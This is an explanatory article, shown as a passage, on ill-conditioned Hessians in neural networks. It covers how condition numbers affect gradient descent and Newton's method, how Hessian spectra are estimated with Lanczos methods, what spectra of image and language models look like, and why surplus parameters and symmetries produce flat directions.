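# Ill-conditioned Hessians in neural networks and their effect on second-order methods

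## What is the Hessian of a loss, and what does its condition number measure?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce a number called the loss. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. The loss Hessian, written H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction the parameters could move. In neural networks these curvatures usually differ by many orders of magnitude, and a matrix with such a spread is called ill-conditioned.

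Ill-conditioning slows down gradient descent. Second-order methods are meant to fix this by dividing each component of the gradient by the curvature in its direction, which amounts to solving a system of linear equations with H. Influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would differ if one training example had been absent, require solving the same kind of system. Ill-conditioning also makes these systems harder to solve accurately, because small errors in the gradient or in H can cause large errors in the solution.

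### Curvature and the quadratic model

Collect the parameters in a vector θ with p entries and write L(θ) for the loss, averaged over the training examples. The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of L. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly moves a short way against it, replacing θ by θ − ηg, where η is the step size. H is the p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. For a small step d, Taylor's theorem gives

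L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

The right-hand side is the local quadratic model of the loss. The curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv. The loss bends upwards along v if this value is positive and downwards if it is negative. If it is zero, higher derivatives determine how the loss bends.

H is symmetric, so it has p mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₚ. H multiplies each vᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ, which is the curvature in that direction. In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, the quadratic model is a sum of p separate parabolas, one along each eigenvector. The curvature in any direction lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

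*Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of Grosse's course notes, shows how unequal curvatures arise by training a linear autoencoder, a two-layer network that compresses 20-dimensional data to 10 numbers and then reconstructs it. Only a weak penalty on the weights determines which rotation of the 10 numbers is optimal. At the optimum, the curvature is about 1.36 in the direction that rescales all the weights and about 0.00042 in a direction that rotates two of the 10 numbers into each other, a ratio of roughly 3,200. Gradient descent quickly brings the loss close to its minimum but takes a very long time to find the right rotation.

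### What the condition number costs gradient descent

The condition number κ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so when H is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), κ is λmax/λmin. Locally, the loss looks like a round bowl when κ is near 1 and like a long, narrow valley when κ is large.

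Take the loss (100x² + y²)/2, with two parameters x and y. The eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so κ = 100. The gradient is (100x, y), and a step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.02, x grows at every step and the method diverges. But with η held below 0.02, y shrinks by less than 2 per cent per step. The best compromise makes the two factors equal in size, which happens at η = 2/101, and both errors then shrink by the factor 99/101. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, give the general rule for a quadratic: the best fixed step size is 2/(λmax + λmin), and the distance to the minimum then shrinks per step by at least the factor

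(κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

Reducing the error by a factor of a million at this rate takes about 6.9κ steps, or about 690 for κ = 100 and 7 million for κ = 10⁶. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) puts the condition numbers of neural networks at 10⁹ or more, which would mean at least about 7 billion steps.

In practice, networks are trained for far fewer than 7 billion steps, partly because the calculation concerns the distance to the minimum rather than the loss. If the example starts at x = y = 1, the loss is 50.5. One step with η = 1/100 takes x to zero and y only to 0.99, but it cuts the loss by 99 per cent, to 0.49. The flat direction therefore takes nearly all the time but accounts for very little of the initial loss. Grosse adds that slow progress in flat directions need not be bad, since those directions may be unimportant or may even correspond to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training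 set). The condition number is a worst-case figure and does not distinguish flat directions that matter from those that do not.

### The Newton step

Newton's method jumps straight to the minimum of the quadratic model. Differentiating the model with respect to d and setting the result to zero gives g + Hd = 0, so the step is the solution of the linear system

Hd = −g, or d = −H⁻¹g.

In the example, multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ divides its first component by 100 and its second by 1. The step is therefore (−x, −y), which reaches the minimum from any starting point. One step would still be enough if the 100 were 10⁶.

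The condition number κ does not affect Newton's method because κ depends on the units of the parameters and the Newton step does not. If x is measured in units ten times finer, so that u = 10x, the loss becomes (u² + y²)/2, a round bowl with κ = 1. Gradient descent behaves quite differently in the two sets of coordinates. *Basic Newton's Method* (Chen, 2024) states that under any invertible linear change of coordinates, the Newton iterates in the new coordinates are the old ones transformed, so Newton's method on a badly conditioned quadratic is the same procedure as on a round one.

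For a loss that is not quadratic the promise is weaker. Chen proves that near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the error before it, so that the number of correct digits roughly doubles. The theorem requires a start within a distance m/(2M) of the minimum, where m is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue there and M limits how fast the Hessian changes from place to place. A very small eigenvalue therefore leaves a very small region in which the theorem guarantees anything. (The size of that region does depend on the choice of coordinates, as Chen notes, so part of this is an artefact of the proof.)

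The more serious trouble comes from the word "exact". In terms of eigenvectors, the Newton step is

d = −Σᵢ (vᵢᵀg / λᵢ) vᵢ,

and an error in the gradient passes through the same divisions. Consider the loss (10⁶x² + y²)/2 at the point x = y = 1. The gradient is (10⁶, 1). Suppose its second component carries an error of size 1, which is a millionth of the gradient's length, and comes out as 2. The Newton step then gets x right and sends y to −1, exactly as far from the minimum as it started. If the component comes out as 0, y does not move at all.

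For a linear system, the condition number κ also measures the largest factor by which a relative error in the right-hand side can grow in the solution. Here an error of one part in a million became an error of about 70 per cent. Errors in the right-hand side are common because optimisers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, and computers round every number they store.

Newton's method has the most to offer over gradient descent when κ is large, but that is also when the Newton step is hardest to compute accurately. The errors are largest in the direction where gradient descent is slowest. Damping, which adds a positive multiple of the identity to the Hessian before inverting it, reduces these errors but also gives up some of the correction for curvature.

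### The two parts of the Hessian

The loss is a composition. The network turns parameters into outputs, and a loss function, usually a simple convex one, turns outputs into a number. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, work through the case of a single output f(θ) with loss ℓ(f). Differentiating once gives ℓ′∇f. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives

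ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f.

With several outputs the same calculation gives, for each training example,

H = JᵀQJ + Σₐ rₐKₐ,

and the full Hessian is the average over examples. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Q contains the second derivatives of the loss function with respect to the outputs. The number rₐ is the derivative of the loss function with respect to output a, and Kₐ is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the parameters.

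The average of the first part is the Gauss-Newton matrix, G. It is the Hessian one would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current parameters and keeping the same loss function. If the loss function is convex in the outputs, Q has no negative eigenvalues, so vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀQ(Jv) ≥ 0 for every v, which means G is positive semidefinite. The residual term, H − G, contains the curvature of the network itself, and any negative eigenvalue of H must then come from it. Some papers define the Gauss-Newton matrix differently. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, leave out Q, which for squared error changes G by at most a constant factor because Q is a multiple of the identity.

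G equals H when the residual term vanishes. For squared error, this happens when the network fits every example perfectly, because rₐ is proportional to the gap between the output and its target. Reaching a minimum of the average loss is not enough, as Grosse stresses. A network too small to fit its training set has a non-zero rₐ on some examples even at its best parameters, and G is then generally inexact. Sagun and colleagues drop the residual term near a minimum on the looser assumption that ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated across examples, which would need to be checked for a given network.

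### Ill-conditioned, singular and indefinite

People often run these three properties together, perhaps because a neural network's Hessian can have all of them at once. A matrix is ill-conditioned if κ is large, singular if at least one eigenvalue is exactly zero, and indefinite if it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. A network with two parameters is enough to separate them. Let the output be the product ab, let the target be 1, and let the loss be (ab − 1)²/2. Then

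G = [b², ab; ab, a²] and H − G = (ab − 1) · [0, 1; 1, 0],

where semicolons separate the rows.

At a = b = 1 the fit is perfect, the residual term is zero, and H has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to a null direction, which raises a and lowers b by the same amount and so leaves the product unchanged to first order. At a = b = 0, G is zero and H consists of the residual term alone, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The gradient is also zero, so the point is a saddle, where the loss rises in one direction and falls in another.

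| Loss and point | Eigenvalues of H | Condition number | Pseudo-condition number | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10⁶x² + y²)/2, anywhere | 10⁶, 1 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | ill-conditioned |
| (ab − 1)²/2 at a = b = 1 | 2, 0 | infinite | 1 | singular |
| (ab − 1)²/2 at a = b = 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 | indefinite |

The Hessian at the saddle has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, but the Newton step is still useless near it. Dividing the gradient by a negative eigenvalue reverses the step along that eigenvector. From a = b = 0.1, the Newton step moves both parameters to about −0.002, almost onto the saddle, and the loss rises from 0.490 to 0.500. More precise arithmetic would not help, because the step is already accurate, but it leads toward a stationary point that is not a minimum.

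If H is singular, the system Hd = −g has either no solution or infinitely many. The usual remedy is the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. It gives the shortest step among those that come closest to solving the system. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026) points out that this step solves the system exactly only when the gradient lies in the range of H, meaning that the gradient has no component along a null direction of H.

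The condition number of every singular matrix is infinite, so it does not distinguish a harmless case like a = b = 1 from a bad one. The pseudo-condition number does, because it is the same ratio computed over only the non-zero singular values. Zhao and colleagues use it for G, arguing that gradient-based methods effectively do not move into the null space of G. For squared error, if Gv = 0 then Jv = 0 on every training example, so moving along v changes no output to first order. The gradient also has no component along v, because it is an average of terms Jᵀr, where r is the vector of the rₐ. The argument is less secure for H, since the residual term can contribute positive or negative curvature in directions where G has none.

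Some published papers call the pseudo-condition number simply the condition number. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses one symbol for both and switches to the pseudo-condition number when H is singular or indefinite. The pseudo-condition number also depends on which eigenvalues count as zero. If the true eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0, it is 100, but if the computer returns the zero as 10⁻¹², the same formula gives 10¹⁴. Anyone reporting a pseudo-condition number from a computed spectrum therefore has to choose a cut-off, and that choice can affect the result more than the network does.

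### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Most methods that use H therefore never form it. They rely on the Hessian-vector product Hv, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v:

Hv = d/dr ∇L(θ + rv), at r = 0.

*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) computes Hv by differentiating the gradient calculation. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a gradient, is a sequence of elementary operations, and applying the rules of calculus to each of them gives a second procedure that outputs Hv. In current software this takes a line or two, for example by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with v, and computing the gradient of that number. One can also approximate Hv by computing the gradient at θ and at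 θ + rv for some small r, subtracting, and dividing by r, but this requires choosing r, and Pearlmutter explains why it loses precision. A small r means adding tiny numbers to large ones and then subtracting two nearly identical gradients, while a large r makes the approximation poor.

A Hessian-vector product takes a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient, whatever the number of parameters. For the linear layers that dominate a language model, *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) counts nine matrix multiplications for the product and three for the gradient. Timings agree reasonably well in a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, which ran an image network (ResNet34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT on one A100 GPU. In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for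 the two transformers, possibly because the library's code for these products was still immature.

Products with H take little compute, but the Newton step needs a product with H⁻¹, and no equally direct method is known for that. The standard substitute is a Krylov solver such as conjugate gradient, which approximates the solution of Hd = −g using repeated Hessian-vector products. The number of products it needs and the accuracy of the result depend on the conditioning of H. The version that minimises ½dᵀHd + gᵀd requires H to be positive definite. For other matrices, Pearlmutter suggests minimising the squared length of Hd + g, but this squares the condition number, so 10⁶ becomes 10¹².

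Rahimi (2026), in *The Hessian of tall-skinny networks is easy to invert*, calls the conditioning of deep networks "notoriously poor" and avoids Krylov solvers. His algorithm instead uses the network's layered structure to solve the system directly. The computation grows linearly with the number of layers and cubically with the layer size. Because H is generally singular, the algorithm still has to solve a damped system with H + εI, and Rahimi warns that the factorisation it relies on is prone to numerical instability.

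## What do the measured Hessians of neural networks look like?

Hessian-vector products also let researchers measure the spectrum of H, the full set of its eigenvalues, in networks whose Hessian is too large for any computer to store. The spectra published since 2016 have the same broad shape, with almost all the eigenvalues close to zero and a small number far larger. In the most detailed measurement of a language model, the small eigenvalues fall off gradually over several orders of magnitude. But no measurement of a large network reaches the smallest eigenvalues, which the condition number depends on.

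### Estimating a spectrum from matrix-vector products

Finding all p eigenvalues of a p × p matrix takes on the order of p³ operations, which is infeasible when p is in the millions. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which numerical analysts have known for decades, instead estimates how many eigenvalues lie in each range. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explained it to a machine-learning audience in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* and built a version that runs on large networks. The method has four steps.

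1. Draw a random vector q₁ of length 1. Its squared components along the p eigenvectors of H add up to 1, and each is 1/p on average, so q₁ is a rough sample of all the eigenvectors at once.
2. Compute Hq₁, subtract the part that lies along q₁, and rescale what remains to length 1. Call the result q₂. Multiply q₂ by H, subtract the parts along q₁ and q₂, rescale, and continue until there are m mutually perpendicular vectors. Each round takes one Hessian-vector product.
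3. Collect the numbers qᵢᵀHqⱼ in a small m × m matrix T. Only the diagonal of T and the entries next to it are non-zero, and step 2 has already produced them.
4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of T. The eigenvalues are called nodes. Each node has a weight, which is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector, and the weights add up to 1.

The weight of a node estimates the fraction of H's eigenvalues that lie near it. Take a matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues, one equal to 100 and the rest equal to 0, and suppose q₁ has equal components along all 1,000 eigenvectors. Two rounds give

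T = [0.1, 3.16; 3.16, 99.9],

whose eigenvalues are 100 and 0, with weights 0.001 and 0.999. Two products have recovered the whole spectrum.

A real Hessian has far more than two distinct eigenvalues, so most nodes stand for large groups of them. For any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1, the weighted average over the nodes equals the average over the true eigenvalues, with each eigenvalue weighted by the squared component of q₁ along its eigenvector. In practice, the method finds large isolated eigenvalues accurately after a few rounds and resolves the many eigenvalues near zero last. The choice of q₁ adds random error, which shrinks as the network grows because each node's weight then averages over more eigenvectors. Ghorbani and colleagues still average over several start vectors in their validation test, and they replace each node with a narrow bell curve to get a smooth density.

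### Exact spectra of small networks

The first spectra came from networks small enough for an exact calculation. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed every eigenvalue for small networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. After training, most eigenvalues were at or very near zero, and a few were large, positive and separate from the rest. These two groups are now usually called the bulk and the outliers. Widening the hidden layers added eigenvalues near zero.

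They then simplified the task to separating two round clusters of points in the plane, using five networks with between 18 and 434 parameters. Each trained network had two isolated eigenvalues, and the extra parameters in the larger networks only added eigenvalues to the bulk. When the clusters overlapped more, so that the networks could no longer separate them perfectly, the two isolated eigenvalues grew by more than the variation the group had seen across more than 5,000 random initialisations.

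In 2017 Sagun and colleagues varied the data and the network separately. To vary the data, they drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters and trained networks of 4,022 to 5,510 parameters to tell the clusters apart. They report that the number of large eigenvalues, or outliers, matches the number of clusters exactly, but the counts in their appendix don't always match. There they count outliers by the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues, by the largest ratio between neighbours, and by a threshold placed at the bend of the curve. For one network trained on 20 clusters, the three counts are 4, 21 and 21. For networks with the tanh activation, the largest-gap rule gives two or three outliers whatever the number of clusters. For networks with the more common ReLU activation, it is fair to say that there are about as many outliers as classes, provided the analyst places the cut-off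 sensibly.

In one experiment, four networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units were trained on the same 1,000 MNIST images. The 120 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian traced nearly the same curve in all four. The training procedure did affect the spectrum, since a small convolutional network trained with batches of 512 examples ended up with larger outlier eigenvalues than the same network trained with batches of 10.

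### Image networks with millions of parameters

Networks of 5,000 parameters might not represent larger ones, for which computing the exact spectrum is impractical. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore tested an estimation method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, on a network small enough to compute the exact spectrum too. The network had one hidden layer and 15,910 parameters, and was trained on 1,000 MNIST images. The bulk of the exact eigenvalues lay between about −0.2 and 0.4, and the outliers reached about 10. With 90 Lanczos steps and ten start vectors, the total area between the estimated and exact densities was 0.0012, where each density has area 1. An older method based on Chebyshev polynomials used the same number of Hessian-vector products and missed almost all the detail.

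They then ran the method on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs. Ninety steps took about 20 hours for ResNet-18, a standard image network with 11 million parameters, and about three days for Inception V3, which has 27 million. For ResNet-18, one run took about half as long as training the network.

The Hessian's spectrum changed most at the very start of training. In ResNet-32, a network of 460,000 parameters trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, large negative eigenvalues dominated at initialisation but had disappeared by step 400, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. The overall shape of the spectrum then stayed stable. ImageNet networks went through the same change, and from then on more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues were close to zero. A second-order optimiser therefore works with a rather different matrix in its first few hundred steps than it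 does later.

The bulk is not negligible, however, because it contains so many eigenvalues. In a fully trained ResNet-32 without batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network), eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half of the sum of the absolute values of all eigenvalues.

Finer features of the spectrum are less certain. Ghorbani and colleagues found that removing the residual connections from ResNet-32, the shortcuts that carry a signal past some of its layers, moved all the eigenvalues towards zero. In *PyHessian*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) found that removing these connections generally increased the largest eigenvalue and the width of the spectrum slightly. Both groups used CIFAR-10, and Yao, Gholami and colleagues tested four depths, including the same ResNet-32. Ghorbani and colleagues show only one network at a single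 step of training, so the second result probably has better support, but the direction of the effect may well depend on how the network is trained and when it is measured.

### A language model over six orders of magnitude

Ghorbani and colleagues smoothed the spectrum with bell curves that have a standard deviation of about 0.003. This is narrow enough to find the outliers, but it blurs together all the eigenvalues smaller than 0.003, which is most of them. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) examined the bulk in more detail by running the Lanczos method for 1,200 steps on a language model.

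The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. It has 150 million parameters, or 168 million counting the layers that convert between tokens (words or pieces of words) and internal vectors. The group trained it on 3 billion tokens of web text, in separate runs with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. They limited the vocabulary to 8,192 tokens so that the conversion layers would hold about 10 per cent of the parameters, as in many larger models. The usual vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have raised that share to 40 per cent, and those layers could have dominated the results.

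They trained with Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, which divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. This amounts to preconditioning with the diagonal matrix P of those estimates, so the curvature that matters for Adam is that of P⁻¹H. The group therefore measured H, G, P⁻¹H and P⁻¹G at three points in each run.

Without extra correction, the method lost accuracy after about 100 steps, because rounding errors stop the Lanczos vectors from staying perpendicular. The group therefore stored all 1,200 vectors for each measurement, about 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs, and corrected each new vector twice against all the earlier ones. A single random start vector was enough. They computed each product over 10 million tokens, and using 100 million made no significant difference. On artificial matrices with known spectra, the estimates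 stayed close to the true values far down the list of eigenvalues.

Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues often fall into two parts. At batch sizes 1 and 64, the first part, or head, contains roughly 8,000 large eigenvalues, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary. This resembles the earlier finding of about one outlier per class, since a language model's classes are the possible next tokens. The head's eigenvectors lie mostly in the final layer, which computes a score for each token. At batch size 1,024, the split disappears from the preconditioned spectrum. Meterez and colleagues suggest that Adam evens out the final layer's curvature fully when batches are large but only partly when they are small.

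The eigenvalues below the head form a long tail that follows a power law. The i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α about 0.96 for G and 0.65 for H. The curvature therefore falls by a factor of about 80 for G and 20 for H between the 100,000th and the 10-millionth eigenvalue. The tail's eigenvectors are spread over all layer types, roughly in proportion to their parameter counts.

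The tail of the spectrum looked nearly the same in every measurement. For G, the curves for all three batch sizes, with and without Adam's preconditioner, differed only by a constant factor between the 100,000th and 10-millionth eigenvalues. The spectra also changed little between the midpoint and the end of training. So Adam changes the large eigenvalues but does little to even out the small ones, and a method meant to do that would need more than a diagonal preconditioner.

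The preconditioner can also make the top of the spectrum worse. At batch size 1,024, P⁻¹H has a few extreme eigenvalues of both signs, and their eigenvectors lie almost entirely in the first layer of each feed-forward block. The group hypothesizes that some neurons there are almost never active. Their gradients would then be nearly always zero, so Adam's estimate of the gradients' typical size would shrink towards zero, and dividing by that estimate would inflate the curvature.

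A spectrum describes the loss at one point, so it is useful only while the quadratic model built there remains accurate. Meterez and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss with a quadratic model based on G and continuing to train on that model. At batch size 64, a model built 90 per cent of the way through training predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10 per cent for a further 8.4 per cent of the run. A model built at the halfway point failed almost immediately. These results are for a learning rate that declines during training; with a constant learning rate, the quadratic models tracked the true loss very poorly.

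### Very large models, ten steps at a time

Other groups have measured much larger language models in much less detail. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) ran ten Lanczos steps on a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek family, using eight GPUs. Each Hessian-vector product took about three hours. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) ran ten steps on OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model.

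Ten steps produce ten nodes. For the 70-billion-parameter model on a sample of Wikipedia text, one node at 0.0145 has almost all the weight. The other nine range from about −82,000 to 21,000, and their combined weight is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, equivalent to about 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues. This is consistent with a huge bulk and a few outliers, but the method reduces the bulk to a single number, so its shape can't be determined from this result.

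The outliers again depended on the data. When Granziol fed random tokens to a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, the spectrum had a large peak near zero and no outliers. With news articles, the spectrum had outliers, and their number grew with the sample size. But Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change in the spectrum of Pythia-160M, a small open model, when they used 30 times as much of its training data, and Meterez and colleagues saw none between 10 and 100 million tokens. Sample size may matter more when the text differs from what the model trained on, or when the sample is very small.

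Measurement settings can also add or remove features in the measured spectrum. Granziol and Juarev compute Hessian-vector products by subtracting two gradients taken a short distance apart, the approximation that Pearlmutter warned about. On Pythia-160M, clear outliers appeared at distances between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the outliers vanished and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. For the 120-billion-parameter model, they used 10⁻⁴, the lower end of the range that worked for Pythia-160M. It is less certain that this range suits a model 750 times larger, although a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Pythia also gave consistent results in that range.

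### Why a single condition number is seldom meaningful

The largest singular value of H is easy to measure, but the Lanczos method cannot resolve the smallest. From m products with H, it can form only polynomials in H of limited degree, and these cannot change sharply between two eigenvalues that are very close together. Meterez and colleagues give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest divided by m². This rule overstates the resolution for H because H also has negative eigenvalues. The method must then resolve both ends of the spectrum before the middle, which they estimate halves the effective number of steps.

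| Measurement | Largest network | Parameters | Lanczos steps | Largest ratio of eigenvalues resolved (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Inception V3 | 27 million | 90 | 8,100 |
| Meterez and colleagues | transformer | 168 million | 1,200 | 1.4 million |
| Granziol | DeepSeek distillation | 70 billion | 10 | 100 |
| Granziol and Juarev | OpenAI open-weight model | 120 billion | 10 | 100 |

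This limit also makes the ratio of the largest node to the smallest an unreliable estimate of the condition number. In Granziol's Wikipedia measurement, the largest node in absolute value is about 82,000 and the smallest is 0.0145, a ratio of 5.7 million. On a sample of news text, the same model gave a largest node of about 72,000 and a smallest of 0.0000011, a ratio of 64 billion. The largest node changed little, but the ratio rose more than 10,000-fold. With ten steps, any eigenvalue smaller than several hundred in absolute value is liable to be absorbed into the central node, whose exact position means very little.

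None of the measurements in the table could confirm or refute the figure of 10⁹ or more from *Towards Guided Descent*, and longer runs would help only up to a point. By the m² rule, resolving a ratio of 10⁹ takes about 32,000 steps, and for the 168-million-parameter transformer the stored vectors would fill about 20 terabytes. The usual 32-bit arithmetic would also be too imprecise. It rounds each number with a relative error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which can shift a computed eigenvalue by a similar fraction of the largest one. For an eigenvalue 10⁹ times smaller than the largest, that shift is about 60 times the eigenvalue itself.

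Even with perfect arithmetic, the smallest eigenvalue might turn out to be exactly zero, which would make the condition number infinite. Granziol considers this possibility for the 70-billion-parameter model and leaves open whether a great many directions of its Hessian are exactly flat or only nearly so. The measured spectra also have no natural place for the cut-off that the pseudo-condition number requires. In the transformer, the power law continues until the error bands become too wide. If it carried on to the last of the 168 million eigenvalues of G, the smallest would be only about 15 times smaller than the 10-millionth. If the spectrum instead dropped more steeply or broke off into zeros, the ratio could be arbitrarily large, or infinite. Zhao and colleagues can use the pseudo-condition number because they derive bounds on it mathematically instead of reading it off a computed spectrum.

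Measurements also depend on how the Hessian is scaled. Meterez and colleagues multiply each layer's part of the Hessian by that layer's learning-rate multiplier before measuring it, so that layers contribute comparably in models of different sizes. This is sensible, but it gives a different condition number from that of the unscaled Hessian.

The condition number does not measure how many eigenvalues are small or how much loss remains in their directions. Under the quadratic model, the loss still removable along eigenvector vᵢ is (vᵢᵀg)²/(2λᵢ). Meterez and colleagues estimated this quantity at the end of training by starting the Lanczos method from the gradient instead of a random vector. In the tail of P⁻¹G, it falls very slowly with i, roughly as i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). If it fell as i^(−0.15) throughout, the 100,000 steepest of the first 10 million directions would contain only about 2 per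 cent of the removable loss. Together, the flat directions account for most of the remaining loss, whereas the flat direction in the previous section's two-parameter example accounted for very little.

The ratio of two eigenvalues at stated positions in the spectrum is measurable and easier to interpret than a condition number. Ghorbani and colleagues, for example, divide the largest eigenvalue by the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes, to describe how far the outliers stand out. This ratio does not change when the Hessian is multiplied by a constant, and a few dozen Lanczos steps are usually enough to estimate it. For the tail, the power-law exponent and the range of positions over which the power law holds are more informative than a condition number.

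## Why do surplus parameters create flat directions?

The measured spectra do not show whether the smallest eigenvalues of H are exactly zero or just small. If a network has more parameters than its training data can determine, some directions must be flat, with eigenvalues of exactly zero. Symmetry also creates flat directions, because many settings of the parameters compute the same function. In both cases the condition number is infinite. But flat directions need not slow training, and adding parameters can improve the conditioning of the remaining directions.

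### Counting constraints

Suppose there are N training examples and the network has K outputs. For a single example, the Jacobian J has K rows, one per output, so the matrix JᵀQJ has rank at most K. (The rank of a symmetric matrix is the number of its non-zero eigenvalues.) G is the average of N such matrices, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so G has rank at most NK. It has p eigenvalues in all, so at least

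p − NK

of them are zero. Sagun and colleagues give the version for one output, p − N. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the bound improves to p − N(K − 1), because adding the same number to all K outputs leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

Ghorbani and colleagues validated their estimates on a network with 15,910 parameters, trained on 1,000 images from ten classes. Its G therefore has at least 5,910 null directions, whatever its weights are.

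*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2021) describes the same count geometrically. Fitting every example exactly means solving NK equations in p unknowns. If p exceeds NK, the solutions typically form a curved surface of dimension p − NK. The loss is zero everywhere on this surface, so H has zero curvature in every direction tangent to it.

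For squared error, H equals G at a perfect fit and has the same null directions. With an imperfect fit, these directions are only approximately flat. If every eigenvalue of the residual term lies between −δ and δ, at least p − NK eigenvalues of H do too. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021, *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*) trained a linear network on data it could fit perfectly, and the computed rank of H began to fall towards that of G only when the training error reached about 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary training stops long before that, which leaves eigenvalues that are small but not zero.

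Cross-entropy makes the approximation less reliable. No predicted probability ever reaches exactly 1, so the residual term never quite reaches zero. As the predicted probabilities of the correct classes approach 1, the entries of Q shrink at the same rate as the derivatives rₐ, so small residuals alone do not make the residual term small compared with G.

When NK exceeds p, the bound is negative and gives no information. This is the normal situation for large models. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, NK is about 1.2 billion and p is 11 million. For the transformer that Meterez and colleagues measured, 3 billion tokens and a vocabulary of 8,192 give an NK of about 25 trillion, some 150,000 times the number of parameters. Yet more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues in the ImageNet networks were close to zero, so counting constraints cannot be what explains them. (Similar examples have similar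 gradients, which leaves far fewer than NK sizeable eigenvalues.)

Liu and colleagues call such models "almost over-parameterized". They conjecture that many large systems behave as if p exceeded NK from initialisation until training stops, even though no perfect fit exists. If they are right, the count still describes the early, high-loss part of training.

### Symmetry

Symmetry produces null directions however much data there is. The earlier two-parameter loss (ab − 1)²/2, which belongs to the network f(x) = abx with input 1 and target 1, is a simple case. Every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, and the Hessian there is

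H = [b², 1; 1, a²],

with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The null direction is (a, −b), in which a grows while b shrinks and the product stays the same. The other eigenvalue depends on where along the valley the network sits. It is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the network computes the same function at both points. The largest stable step size for gradient descent is 50 times smaller at the second.

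With two parameters and one example, the count p − NK gives one null direction. With a million examples, the count is negative, but the output still depends on the parameters only through the product ab. Every row of J is therefore a multiple of (b, a), so G still has rank 1 and one null direction.

At any stationary point, H also has a null direction of this kind, even if the network fits the data badly. A symmetry moves the parameters along a curve of constant loss, and if the gradient is zero at one point on the curve, it is zero at every point. H multiplied by the curve's direction is the rate at which the gradient changes along the curve, so this product is zero. Away from stationary points, G keeps the null direction, but the loss may curve along it.

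Larger networks have many such symmetries.

- **Rescaling.** A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore changes nothing. For networks with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues prove that this removes at least one from the rank of G for every neuron, and they observe the same in deeper networks.
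- **Products of matrices.** If two weight matrices W₁ and W₀ act in succession with nothing non-linear between them, then W₁B and B⁻¹W₀ give the same product for any invertible matrix B, as O'Leary-Roseberry and Ghattas (2020), in *Ill-Posedness and Optimization Geometry for Nonlinear Neural Network Training*, note for linear networks. An inner width of m gives m² null directions. The value and output matrices of a transformer's attention heads form such a product. With heads of size 64 in a model of width 768, about 4 per cent of the directions in those two matrices are flat.
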